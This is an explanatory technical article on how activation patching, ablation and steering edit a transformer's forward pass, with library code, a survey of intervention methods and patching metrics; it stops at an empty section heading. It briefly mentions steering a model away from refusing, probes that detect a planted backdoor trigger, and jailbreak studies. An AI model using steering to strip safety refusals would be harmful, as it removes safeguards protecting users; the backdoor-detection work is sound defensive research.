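# Write Access to a Language Model's Forward Pass: What Activation Patching, Ablation and Steering Require

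## How a language model computes, and where its computation can be changed

A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next, computing a very large number of intermediate values along the way. Activation patching, ablation and steering are methods for changing some of those values while the model is running. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, use patching and ablation mostly for experiments in which they alter one value and observe the effect on the output. Steering can also be used in practice to push a model towards or away from a behaviour, such as refusing a request, without retraining it.

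Activation patching, ablation and steering require an interface that lets the user change the numbers at a particular place in the model's computation, which a chat window does not allow. The network's design determines which places exist and what a change at each one can do. Nearly all current assistants use the transformer design. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, names the transformer as the main object of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The relevant variant here is the decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right.

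### One prompt through the network

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) introduces its method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, though an uncommon word like "Colosseum" may well be split into two or three. For simplicity, we assume it is one token, so the prompt has four, at positions 1 to 4.

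Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, and the model starts by looking up the embeddings of the prompt's four tokens. All vectors in this main line of the computation have the same length, d. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096. This prompt would enter Gaperon's first layer as four vectors, or 16,384 numbers.

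Let h[0,t] stand for the embedding at position t, and h[l,t] for the vector at position t after layer l. Every layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its output to what is already there:

h[l,t] = h[l−1,t] + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add, h[l,t] is the sum of the embedding at position t and everything that layers 1 to l have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays in it until another layer cancels it. The sum doesn't record where its terms came from, so layer 11 processes a vector that a user added at layer 10 just as it would if the network had added the same vector.

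The attention block moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from each h[l−1,t]: a query, a key and a value. To update position 4, the head takes the dot product of the query at position 4 with each of the keys at positions 1 to 4, turns the four scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the four values. A final matrix maps this average back to length d. If the head puts most of its weight on position 2, most of what it adds at "in" comes from "Colosseum". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a head's output at position i as a sum over positions j ≤ i only, so a token's update never includes information from tokens to its right.

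The MLP block works on one position at a time. It takes the vector at position t, with the attention output of the same layer already added, and multiplies it by a matrix, usually producing a vector with several times as many entries. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and uses a second matrix to map the result back to d entries. The entries after the nonlinear function are the neurons. Since the function acts on each of them separately, a single neuron is a reasonable thing to study or change. A single coordinate of the residual stream usually isn't, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behavior.

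The update formula leaves out normalisation. In modern models, each block works on a copy of the stream vector that has been divided by a measure of its overall size. Interpretability papers usually fold this step into the neighbouring matrices, but it matters for edits because adding a very large vector to the stream shrinks everything else in the normalised copy.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts each vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the logits at the last position determine the next token, so the model must predict "Rome" from h[32,4]. The embedding of "in" contains no information about landmarks, so attention somewhere in the 32 layers must have carried the relevant information from position 2 to position 4.

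Some transformers have several parallel residual streams instead of a single vector at each layer and position. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) proposes such a design, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes the resulting state as a matrix of n streams by d numbers, with learned weights mixing the streams from layer to layer. A user who wants to change "the residual stream after layer 10" in such a model also has to specify which stream.

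### What a change can reach

Suppose a user overwrites h[10,2], the vector at "Colosseum" after layer 10. Layer 11 starts from the new vector at position 2, so h[11,2] changes, and with it every later layer at that position. The attention heads of layer 11 also compute a key and a value from h[10,2], and positions 3 and 4 draw on both, so h[11,3] and h[11,4] can change too. Position 1 cannot, because its attention sum stops at position 1. Nor can the other positions at layer 10, since positions exchange information only inside an attention block and the next one belongs to layer 11. The general rule is short:

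A change to h[l,t] can affect h[l′,t′] only if l′ > l and t′ ≥ t.

In a 32-layer model with four positions, an edit to h[10,2] can change the outputs of the 22 later layers at positions 2, 3 and 4, which is 66 of the 128 layer outputs. The same edit at h[10,4] can change only the 22 later outputs at position 4. An edit to h[32,2] changes no other layer output, only the logits at position 2, which are not used to choose the next token.

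Within a layer, attention runs before the MLP, so a change to the attention output at layer 10 affects the MLP output at layer 10. A change to h[10,t] takes effect only from layer 11.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same structure as a proposition: the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. If a user replaced h[10,t] at all four positions with the vectors from another four-token prompt, the rest of the pass would be identical to the pass on that other prompt, and the user would learn nothing from the experiment. An informative edit leaves most of the stream unchanged, so an interface has to let the user choose which part to change.

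### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces one new token, so longer answers take many passes. In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes all positions in the prompt in parallel. In each later pass, called decoding, it runs only the token it has just produced through the layers. For example, it runs "Rome" at position 5 through the layers to produce the token for position 6, and it repeats this process with each new token until it stops.

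At position 5, every attention head needs the keys and values of positions 1 to 4. These have not changed, because earlier positions never depend on later ones, so the software stores them during prefill and reuses them at every decoding step. This store is the key-value cache. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a forward pass as a function that takes the new token and the existing cache, and returns the next token and the entries to append. The cache gets large. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the vLLM serving engine, calculates the size for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each token adds two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, which takes about 800 kilobytes at two bytes a number.

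Unlike keys and values, the residual stream is not cached. Kwon and colleagues describe activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each token, as short-lived data that take up only a small part of the memory. In ordinary generation, h[10,2] exists briefly during prefill, and the model never computes it again. The keys and values that layer 11 and later layers derived from it, directly or indirectly, stay in the cache. A user who wants to copy or change h[10,2] therefore has to do so while it exists, although the effects of a change can persist through the cache. An edit can also affect later passes by changing which token the model picks, since that token becomes the input to the next pass and generation continues from different text.

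### Text, reads and writes

An ordinary interface takes text and returns text. A user can replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre" and see the answer change from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that the answer depends on the landmark. It does not show where in the 32 layers the model gets the city from the landmark, because changing a word changes the residual stream at that position from the first layer, and every later value that depends on it.

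Read access lets the user copy an activation without affecting the computation. Write access lets the user change an activation during the forward pass, so that everything downstream uses the new value. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a library and a shared service for such experiments, built around these two operations, which it calls getters and setters. In one example of a write, the code runs Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP block to 10, at the last position only. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, replacing "truth" with "lie", without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

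Researchers can do much with read access alone. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. A probe may be enough for detection. Barez and colleagues describe work on a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour, in which simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Reading an internal value can show that information is present, but not that it affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first value recovers i + j without error on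 every input, but it would do the same in a network that adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Writing to that value distinguishes the two networks. If it is overwritten with 9, the sum it would hold for the input (4, 5, 6), the output of the first network is still 6, while the two-step network would output 9 + 3 = 12.

Trained models show the same gap between reading a property from activations and changing it by writing to them, though less cleanly. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it hits a dead end. Linear probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, with a score of about 0.94 by the end of the solution (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers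 then added correctness directions to the activations to try to get more right answers. On 256 test problems, the best settings for the attention heads fixed 5 wrong answers and broke 3 or 4 right ones. Adding the probe's direction at all 22 heads fixed 3 and broke 7. Even a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent gain. The model is tiny, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

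*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two much larger models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which handle images as well as text. Probes were informative in both models. Intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and intervening on more directions at once did not make it selective. The probe results did not predict this difference. Elazar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They found that a probe's performance on a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the model's task.

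If a write changes the output in the predicted way, that is good evidence that the model uses what was there. A write that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may still use the information, because a second copy elsewhere can serve the same function, as Barez and colleagues warn. Later layers may also undo the edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the activations just after that layer, but the effect faded within a few more layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering over a range of layers did affect the output. Someone whose interface allowed only one edit per pass would have missed this effect and drawn the wrong conclusion.

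Writes also require more resources than reads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that methods that can identify causes need more specialised data than probes do. Each new edit also requires at least part of another forward pass, whereas one stored set of activations can serve any number of probes. It therefore makes sense to use reads to find candidates and then writes to test them.

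The three methods differ in what the researcher writes into the model's activations. In activation patching, the researcher stores activations from one run, say on "The Louvre is in", and writes them over the matching activations in another run, on "The Colosseum is in", to see whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". In ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with a value meant to remove its information, such as zero or an average over many texts. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction d to the activations, replacing h[l,t] with h[l,t] + d, to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

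## The parts of a write: site, position, value, operation and timing

The names patching, ablation and steering leave a lot open. Someone who wants a server to steer a model away from refusing still has to specify where to add the vector, at which tokens and for how long. A full description of a write contains five choices:

1. the site, which may be the residual stream after layer 10, a single attention head or a few neurons
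2. the positions of the tokens to change
3. the forward passes in which the change applies
4. the source of the new value
5. the operation that combines the new value with the old one

Let a be the model's activation at the chosen site and one of the chosen positions, and let v be the new value. In each chosen pass, the software substitutes f(a, v) for a, and everything downstream uses the result. The function f is the operation. It can replace the activation (f = v), add to it (f = a + v), scale it (f = c·a for some number c) or project out a direction (f = a − (a·u)u, where u is a vector of length one). If a is (3, 4) and both v and u are (1, 0), then replacing gives (1, 0), adding gives (4, 4), scaling by 2 gives (6, 8) and projecting out u gives (0, 4). The operation can also be some other function, and a few of the methods below need one.

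The value v can be a constant like zero, a vector the user prepared earlier, an activation from another run, or something the user's code computes from an earlier layer of the same pass.

With a key-value cache, the model runs each token through the layers only once, so a token's position determines its pass. Passes are still listed separately because users don't know in advance how many tokens the model will generate, and they need a way to specify "every pass from now on". Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming framework in which users attach hooks to parts of a network, and a hook normally runs whenever the network reaches that part. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) notes that PyTorch hooks don't track state or time, and that the pyvene library had to add this tracking.

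The three methods look like this in the five-part form, with the landmark prompt as the example:

| | Activation patching | Mean ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Residual stream after layer 10 | Output of one attention head | Residual stream after layer 10 |
| Positions | 2 ("Colosseum") | All | All |
| Passes | Prefill | Prefill | Prefill and every decoding pass |
| Source of value | Same site and position in a run on "The Louvre is in" | Average of the head's output over many texts | A fixed vector |
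| Operation | Replace | Replace | Add |

These are typical settings, and each method has variants. Patching and mean ablation use the same operation but take v from different sources. For mean ablation, the user can compute the average once and reuse it on any prompt. Patching needs activations from a second run for every new pair of prompts, so the interface must either keep them on the server or let the user upload them.

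### The NNsight intervention graph

The five choices describe one write, but experiments often combine several reads and writes with calculations in between. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe such combinations in a general way by treating the model's forward pass as a graph with two types of node. Variable nodes are values, such as the stream after layer 10. Apply nodes are operations, which in NNsight correspond to PyTorch modules, the components programmers use to build a network. Edges run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces.

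The user's edit is a second, usually much smaller graph of the same kind. A getter is an edge from a value in the model to an operation in the user's graph, and a setter is an edge from a value in the user's graph back to an operation in the model. Interleaving joins the two graphs. NNsight does this by attaching PyTorch hooks to the modules that the user's code refers to. When the model reaches one of these modules, the hook runs the part of the user's graph that depends on that module, and the model continues with whatever the setter supplies. NNsight removes the hooks at the end.

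Suppose a user reads h[10,4], doubles it and adds the result to h[20,4]. The getter reads the value after layer 10 and the setter writes the sum at the input of layer 21, so the doubled value is ready before layer 21 runs. The user can't make the new value of h[10,4] depend on h[20,4]. Layer 11 would then depend on the output of layer 20, which already depends on layer 11. The combined graph would contain a loop, so there would be no order in which to run it.

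Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues exclude such loops with a rule. Suppose a getter connects the model value x to the user's operation b, and a setter connects the user's value y to the model's operation g. The edit is valid only if no path leads from g to x in the model and none leads from y to b in the user's graph. In the impossible example, g is layer 11 and x is the stream after layer 20, so a path leads from g to x through ten layers. The rule applies to getters and setters in the same edit, so an experiment can still write at an early layer and separately read a later one to see the effect. nnsight's quick-start example does this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, by zeroing the first layer's output and saving the seventh's.

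Writing a later layer's activation to an earlier layer takes two runs. The user runs the model once and stores h[20,4], then runs it again and writes the stored vector, or something computed from it, to h[10,4]. In the second run, h[20,4] will generally differ from the stored value because the edit changes it. The experiment is therefore ordinary patching with a later layer as the source, and it doesn't find a state in which the two layers agree.

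NNsight's sessions let later passes in an experiment use values from earlier ones. A remote server receives the whole session as one request, so stored activations stay on the server. Without a session, the user has to download the activations and upload them again. This is fine for a single vector, but the activations for a whole prompt are much larger. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream takes up about 8 megabytes at one layer and about 260 megabytes across all layers, at two bytes per number.

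Current versions of the library are stricter than the graph rule in one respect. The user's statements run alongside the forward pass, so they must appear in the order the model reaches the sites. In NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* (NDIF is the shared service that runs NNsight experiments), an example that reads layer 2's output before layer 1's fails with an error, even though neither read depends on the other.

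### Setting three neurons to 10

The example from the NNsight paper that turns "truth" into "lie" is small enough to follow line by line. The site is a set of three neurons, numbers 394, 5490 and 8929, in the MLP block of layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. (Code counts from zero, so this is the seventeenth layer.) The position is the last token of "The truth is the", the pass is the only one the model runs, the value is the constant 10, and the operation is replacement. With a plain PyTorch hook, the write looks roughly like this:

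```python
def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The module `down_proj` is the MLP's second matrix. Its input is the vector of neuron values, so the hook has to run just before it. PyTorch passes the module's inputs to `set_neurons`, and the first input is an array whose three axes are the prompt within the batch, the position and the neuron. The colon selects every prompt, −1 selects the last position, and the list selects the neurons. The function overwrites those entries, and `down_proj` then runs on the altered vector. The last line removes the hook, which would otherwise change every later run.

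In NNsight, the user writes the assignment directly:

```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    site = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
    site.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = lm.output.save()
```

The `with` block marks the code that NNsight interleaves with the model, and `save` marks a value to keep afterwards. Adding `remote=True` to the first line sends the same experiment to NDIF. In the intervention graph, a getter passes the neuron vector to an operation that overwrites three entries, and a setter passes the result to `down_proj`. The write needs the getter even though the new value is a constant, because the other neurons have to keep the values the model gave them.

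The example works because the neuron values happen to be the input of a module. Hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, according to the documentation of graphpatch, another patching library. A user who wants a value from the middle of a module has to rewrite the model's code. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have different sites available, depending on how their programmers divided the code into modules. The current nnsight avoids much of this problem with its `.source` feature, which traces the steps inside a module.

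### What twenty published methods need

An interface that offered every site and every function would be very general, but probably hard to build and secure. In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed what 20 existing methods for monitoring or changing a model while it runs use. The methods covered safety, reasoning, truthfulness, knowledge and feature extraction. They sorted the methods by four properties: whether the method reads, writes or writes conditionally; what triggers it; which part of a layer (the submodule) it accesses; and how many layers it accesses. They used the results to design an extension of the vLLM serving engine.

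A conditional write applies only if a test succeeds. In the Conditional Refusal method, the software reads the activation after the MLP block of layer 12 and computes its cosine similarity to a "condition" vector. It adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. SEAL, a method for adjusting how models reason, acts only when particular tokens appear in the text. Both tests depend on what the model is processing, unlike an operator's decision to switch a method on for some users' requests.

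Conditional writes fit the five-part form if v can come from a calculation in the same pass. Here v is the refusal vector multiplied by 1 or 0, depending on the test. The intervention graph has a getter at layer 12 and a setter at each later layer. The loop rule still applies, so Blum and colleagues' compiler rejects any conditional write whose test does not run at a strictly earlier layer than the write. With only plain reads and writes, a user could run the prompt once, do the test on their own computer and then run the prompt again with or without the vector. This roughly doubles the work for a single prompt, and testing each newly generated token would require a round trip to the server per token.

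Blum and colleagues describe ten methods in detail and assign each of the 20 to one of these as its representative. Counting all 20 by their representatives gives:

| What the method does | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Writes to the output of MLP or attention blocks, always | 7 |
| Writes to the output of MLP blocks, if a test succeeds | 3 |
| Writes inside the attention block | 1 |
| Writes to router scores, if a test succeeds | 2 |
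| Reads the output of an MLP block | 3 |
| Reads attention scores | 4 |

Adding a steering vector to the output of an MLP or attention block is equivalent to adding it to the residual stream just after the block, because the layer adds the block's output to the stream. The two sites are not interchangeable for other operations. Zeroing a block's output removes one contribution, whereas zeroing the stream removes everything the model has computed so far at that position.

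If we count these methods as residual-stream writes, an interface that offered nothing else would cover 7 of the 20, or 35%. Conditions raise the share to half. Reads at the same sites add another three methods, mostly probes, for a total of 13. The remaining seven work with values inside a layer:

- Four methods read attention scores, the weights that each token gives to earlier tokens. Three of these use them to detect hallucinations and one to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.
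- Truthful Intervention, which pushes a model towards true answers, adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, before the attention block's final matrix maps them back to the residual stream.
- SteerMoE and one related method change router scores. These exist only in mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs (the experts) in a layer and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A write to the residual stream could influence the router's choice, but it would also change the input to the experts.

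The number of layers matters as much as the submodule. Seven of the ten representative methods write, and only SAKE, a method for changing what a model treats as fact, writes at a single layer. The other six write at several or all layers, so an interface that allowed only one edit per pass would exclude them.

These counts are rough because methods that share a representative can differ in detail and twenty papers are a small sample. Blum and colleagues also chose methods that could run on live traffic, so activation patching between prompts isn't on the list. None of their four properties covers where a new value comes from. Residual-stream writes can probably cover a smaller share of research, which depends heavily on patching and often on single heads or neurons.

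### Prompts, logits and weights

Each of the older methods for changing a model's behavior differs from a write in what it can reach. Developers already offer some of these methods to the public.

Changing the prompt can only change the embeddings to those of other tokens in the vocabulary. A write can set the activation at any layer to any vector, including one that no text would produce, without changing earlier layers. But a model may behave strangely when an activation is unlike any that occurred in training, and the result may then reveal little about how the model normally operates.

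Some text interfaces let users raise or lower the scores (logits) of chosen tokens before sampling, which is known as logit bias. It acts after the last layer, so it can make "Paris" more likely without changing what any layer computes in that pass. It affects later passes only through the sampled token. Logit bias could be called a write whose site is the logits and whose operation is addition, but it can't help researchers find which layer connects the Colosseum with Rome.

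Editing weights changes the model's matrices. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list it separately from interventions in their summary of what research code does, although NNsight supports both. The same weights serve every position, every pass and every user of the model. An edit to the weights of layer 16 would affect all the tokens of "The truth is the" and every later prompt until someone restored the original weights, whereas the three-neuron write affects one token in one run. NDIF therefore does not let users edit the parameters of its shared models and gives them a copy to work with. The line between weight edits and activation writes is not completely sharp, which matters for steering. Adding one fixed vector at every position in every pass can be equivalent to changing a bias term in the weights.

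### One write in three libraries

TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight are widely used libraries for this work, and all three rely on PyTorch hooks underneath. They differ mostly in how the user states the five choices. The code below sets the residual stream at "Spain" to zero after the sixth layer of GPT-2, on the prompt "The capital of Spain is":

```python
# TransformerLens 3
def zero_token(act, hook):
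    act[:, 3] = 0
    return act
bridge.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", zero_token)])

# pyvene
edited = pv.IntervenableModel({"layer": 5, "component": "block_output",
    "source_representation": torch.zeros(768)}, model=gpt2)
edited(base=tokens, unit_locations={"base": 3})

# nnsight 0.8
with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, 3] = 0
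    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

In TransformerLens, the user specifies the site by name and everything else with a function. The library calls the function with the activation at that site, and the function returns a replacement of the same shape, or nothing if it only reads the activation. The function can apply any operation at any position, but the user has to program both. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* includes a short patching example that returns the stored activation for the whole prompt. With prompts of equal length, this is the uninformative edit that overwrites every position, so the user has to restrict the function to some positions or use the library's ready-made tools for going through layers and positions one by one.

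Timing in TransformerLens depends on how the user attaches the hook. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after one forward pass. A hook attached by hand stays until the user clears it, and the normal clearing command does not remove hooks marked as permanent.

Code written for older versions of TransformerLens may need changes. The library used to reimplement every model it supported, which gave all models the same site names. But support for new architectures took a long time to arrive, and any difference from the original implementation could introduce bugs. TransformerLens 3 instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, and adds uniform hook points to it. The site that used to be `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is now `blocks.5.hook_out`, and a compatibility mode accepts the old name.

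In pyvene, the user names the layer and component in a configuration, supplies the positions in the call, and chooses the operation from a list. The pyvene documentation lists classes for swapping in another activation, adding, subtracting, zeroing, adding noise and working in a rotated coordinate system, among others. Of the three interfaces, this is the closest to the five-part definition. To patch from "The capital of Italy is", the user passes that prompt as the source, and pyvene runs it and copies the activations across. Users can supply their own functions, but Wu recommends the built-in types for writes they want to save and share. A configuration made only of built-in types is plain data, so a server could check it without running any of the user's code, which is important when the user is a stranger.

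Position numbers are easy to get wrong in any of these libraries. Wu's tutorial calls location 3 the third token, but an equivalent example in the same tutorial, written with explicit array indices, shows that it is the fourth, "Spain". An error like this raises no warning. The write is applied to "of" or "is" instead, and the edit appears to have little effect.

In NNsight, the user writes ordinary Python that refers to the model's own modules, instead of filling in a form or writing a separate function. Sites keep the names the model's programmers chose, so code for one architecture may not run on another. Because the code can use any value the model has already computed, conditional writes and calculations across layers need no special support. An edit lasts for one trace by default, but the user can also make it persistent, or loop over the generation steps and act on each one separately.

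NNsight code can also stop working correctly when the models' code changes. The patching example in the 2024 paper uses `output[0]` to get a layer's activations, because the layer returned several values and the activations came first. According to the documentation of version 0.8.4, from November 2026, a GPT-2 layer now returns only the activations, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. A line meant to zero the layer for all prompts would zero it for only that one.

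## Patching activations from one prompt into another

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If moving an activation from one run to the other changes the answer, the activation must carry information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that other pairs isolate other information. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the prompt's language. A pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" shows where the model determines which fact about the Colosseum to give.

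With the landmark pair, the procedure is:

1. Run "The Louvre is in" (the source run) and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in" (the destination run) without changes, and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace h[10,2] with the stored vector from the same layer and position. Note the two logits again.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other layer and position.

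Patching each of four tokens at each of 32 layers takes 128 runs. We know some of the results in advance, so they serve as checks. Both prompts begin with "The", so position 1 holds the same vectors in both runs and a patch there should do nothing. Overwriting the embedding at position 2 turns the destination prompt into the source prompt, so the answer must switch completely. Overwriting h[32,4], the last vector before the logits, must also switch it. In between, if patches at position 2 stop switching the answer around layer 15, and patches at position 4 start switching it at about the same depth, then attention probably moved the landmark information from position 2 to position 4 around that layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a simpler check, that patching nothing gives exactly the unpatched output.

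### Scoring a patch

Many patches shift the logits without changing the answer, so researchers need a score for partial effects. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the change in D so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patched run behaves like the source run:

score = (D_patched − D_destination) / (D_source − D_destination)

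Here is the calculation on invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 17 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Destination, unpatched | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch at h[10,2] | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Patch at h[16,2] | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Patch at h[16,3] | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.375 |

After the patch at h[16,2], the model still answers "Rome", so a metric that only counted changed answers would miss that the patch moved D a quarter of the way. The last row shows a weakness of the score. That patch did nothing for "Paris" and only damaged "Rome", but it scores higher than the patch above it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two answers separately. The score also becomes unstable if both prompts give nearly the same D. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form and excludes cases with a denominator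 of 0.05 or less.

Probability is a more familiar measure, but it can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this with indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed the menu to" with the recipient's name, here "Mary". Attention head 11.10 in GPT-2 small is known to lower the right name's score. The right name's average probability in the unpatched destination run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the researchers' threshold of about 0.027. They would have missed the head using probability alone, but the logit difference revealed it.

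The metric affects what the interface must return. A logit difference needs two numbers per run, one for each token being compared. The interface can return log-probabilities instead of logits, because both tokens share the same normalising term and it cancels in the subtraction. Comparing the whole output distribution requires a number for every token in the vocabulary, unless the server does the comparison.

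The method of altering the prompt also affects the results. Some experiments use one prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, which requires an extra write at the start of the pass. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another landmark or name. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peaks in the middle MLP layers were two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. In IOI, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, so the noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, which also avoids the extra write.

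### Denoising and noising

Researchers call the prompt that shows the behaviour under study the clean prompt, and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising, a form of ablation called resample ablation, copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones disrupt the behaviour. If the behaviour is answering "Rome", the procedure above is noising, because the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre activations disrupt that answer.

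The two directions can pick out different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a circuit of three components. A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Let each component be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching A then gives:

| | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A (A = 1, B = 0) | C = 0, behaviour not restored | C = 1, behaviour restored |
| Noise A (A = 0, B = 1) | C = 0, behaviour broken | C = 1, behaviour intact |

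The same holds for B. In the AND circuit, denoising finds only C, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that A and B don't matter. Relying on noising in the OR circuit would lead to the same mistake. Real models contain both structures. A head that needs an earlier head's output behaves like an AND, and two heads behave like an OR when either is enough.

A successful denoising patch shows that restoring a vector is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, but not that the mechanism is located where the vector was patched in. The vector copied from the clean run already contains the results of earlier layers' computation, so restoring it can bring the behaviour back even if most of the relevant computation happened in those layers.

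Running both directions doubles the number of patched runs but needs no new kind of access. Finding an AND pair by denoising requires more access, because the user has to restore A and B in the same pass. With 1,200 sites, the 719,400 possible pairs are too many to test one by one. Researchers sometimes patch a window of neighbouring layers together instead. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times those from patching the layers separately and adding the results. Such a peak may reflect the combined effect of several layers, so it isn't good evidence about any one of them.

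### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show whether component A acts on the output directly or through a later component B. Path patching changes what B receives from A and leaves A's other effects alone.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. Suppose the first layer doubles its input and the second squares its input. For an input of 1, the first layer adds 2, which makes 3, and the second adds 9, which makes 12. For an input of 2, the first layer's output would be 4. Patching this 4 into the run on 1 makes the sum 5 after the first layer, and the second layer then adds 25, for a total of 30. To patch only the path from the first layer to the second, we give the second layer 5 as its input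 but keep the running sum at 3, so the total is 3 + 25 = 28. The full patch therefore raises the total by 18, of which 16 passes through the second layer and 2 goes directly to the output.

No single write to the running sum can do this, because the second layer would have to receive one value while the sum kept another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped the IOI circuit, uses four forward passes instead. The first two run the original and altered prompts and store their activations. The third runs the original prompt again, with the sending head set to its value from the altered prompt, every other head frozen at its original value, and the MLPs recomputed. The researchers save the value the receiving component would have computed in this pass, and in the fourth they write it into an otherwise normal run on the original prompt.

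The third pass requires the most from an interface. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing a head in the first layer takes one write for the sender and up to 132 to freeze the heads in later layers. The writes have to reach individual heads, since a write to the residual stream would overwrite the contributions of all of them. The frozen values come from one stored run and the sender's value from another. If the receiver is a frozen head, the user also needs to read the value the model computed for it before the write replaces that value. An interface that returned only the value after the write would return the frozen value, which the user already has.

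Path patching can show that an explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a small transformer continues repeated text. In that account, one head records at each token which token came before it, and a second head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. If this is right, only certain paths into the second head matter. When they gave the other paths activations from unrelated text, the account explained 28.2% of the effect of these heads. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the current token raised the figure to 48.6%.

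### Storing and moving the activations

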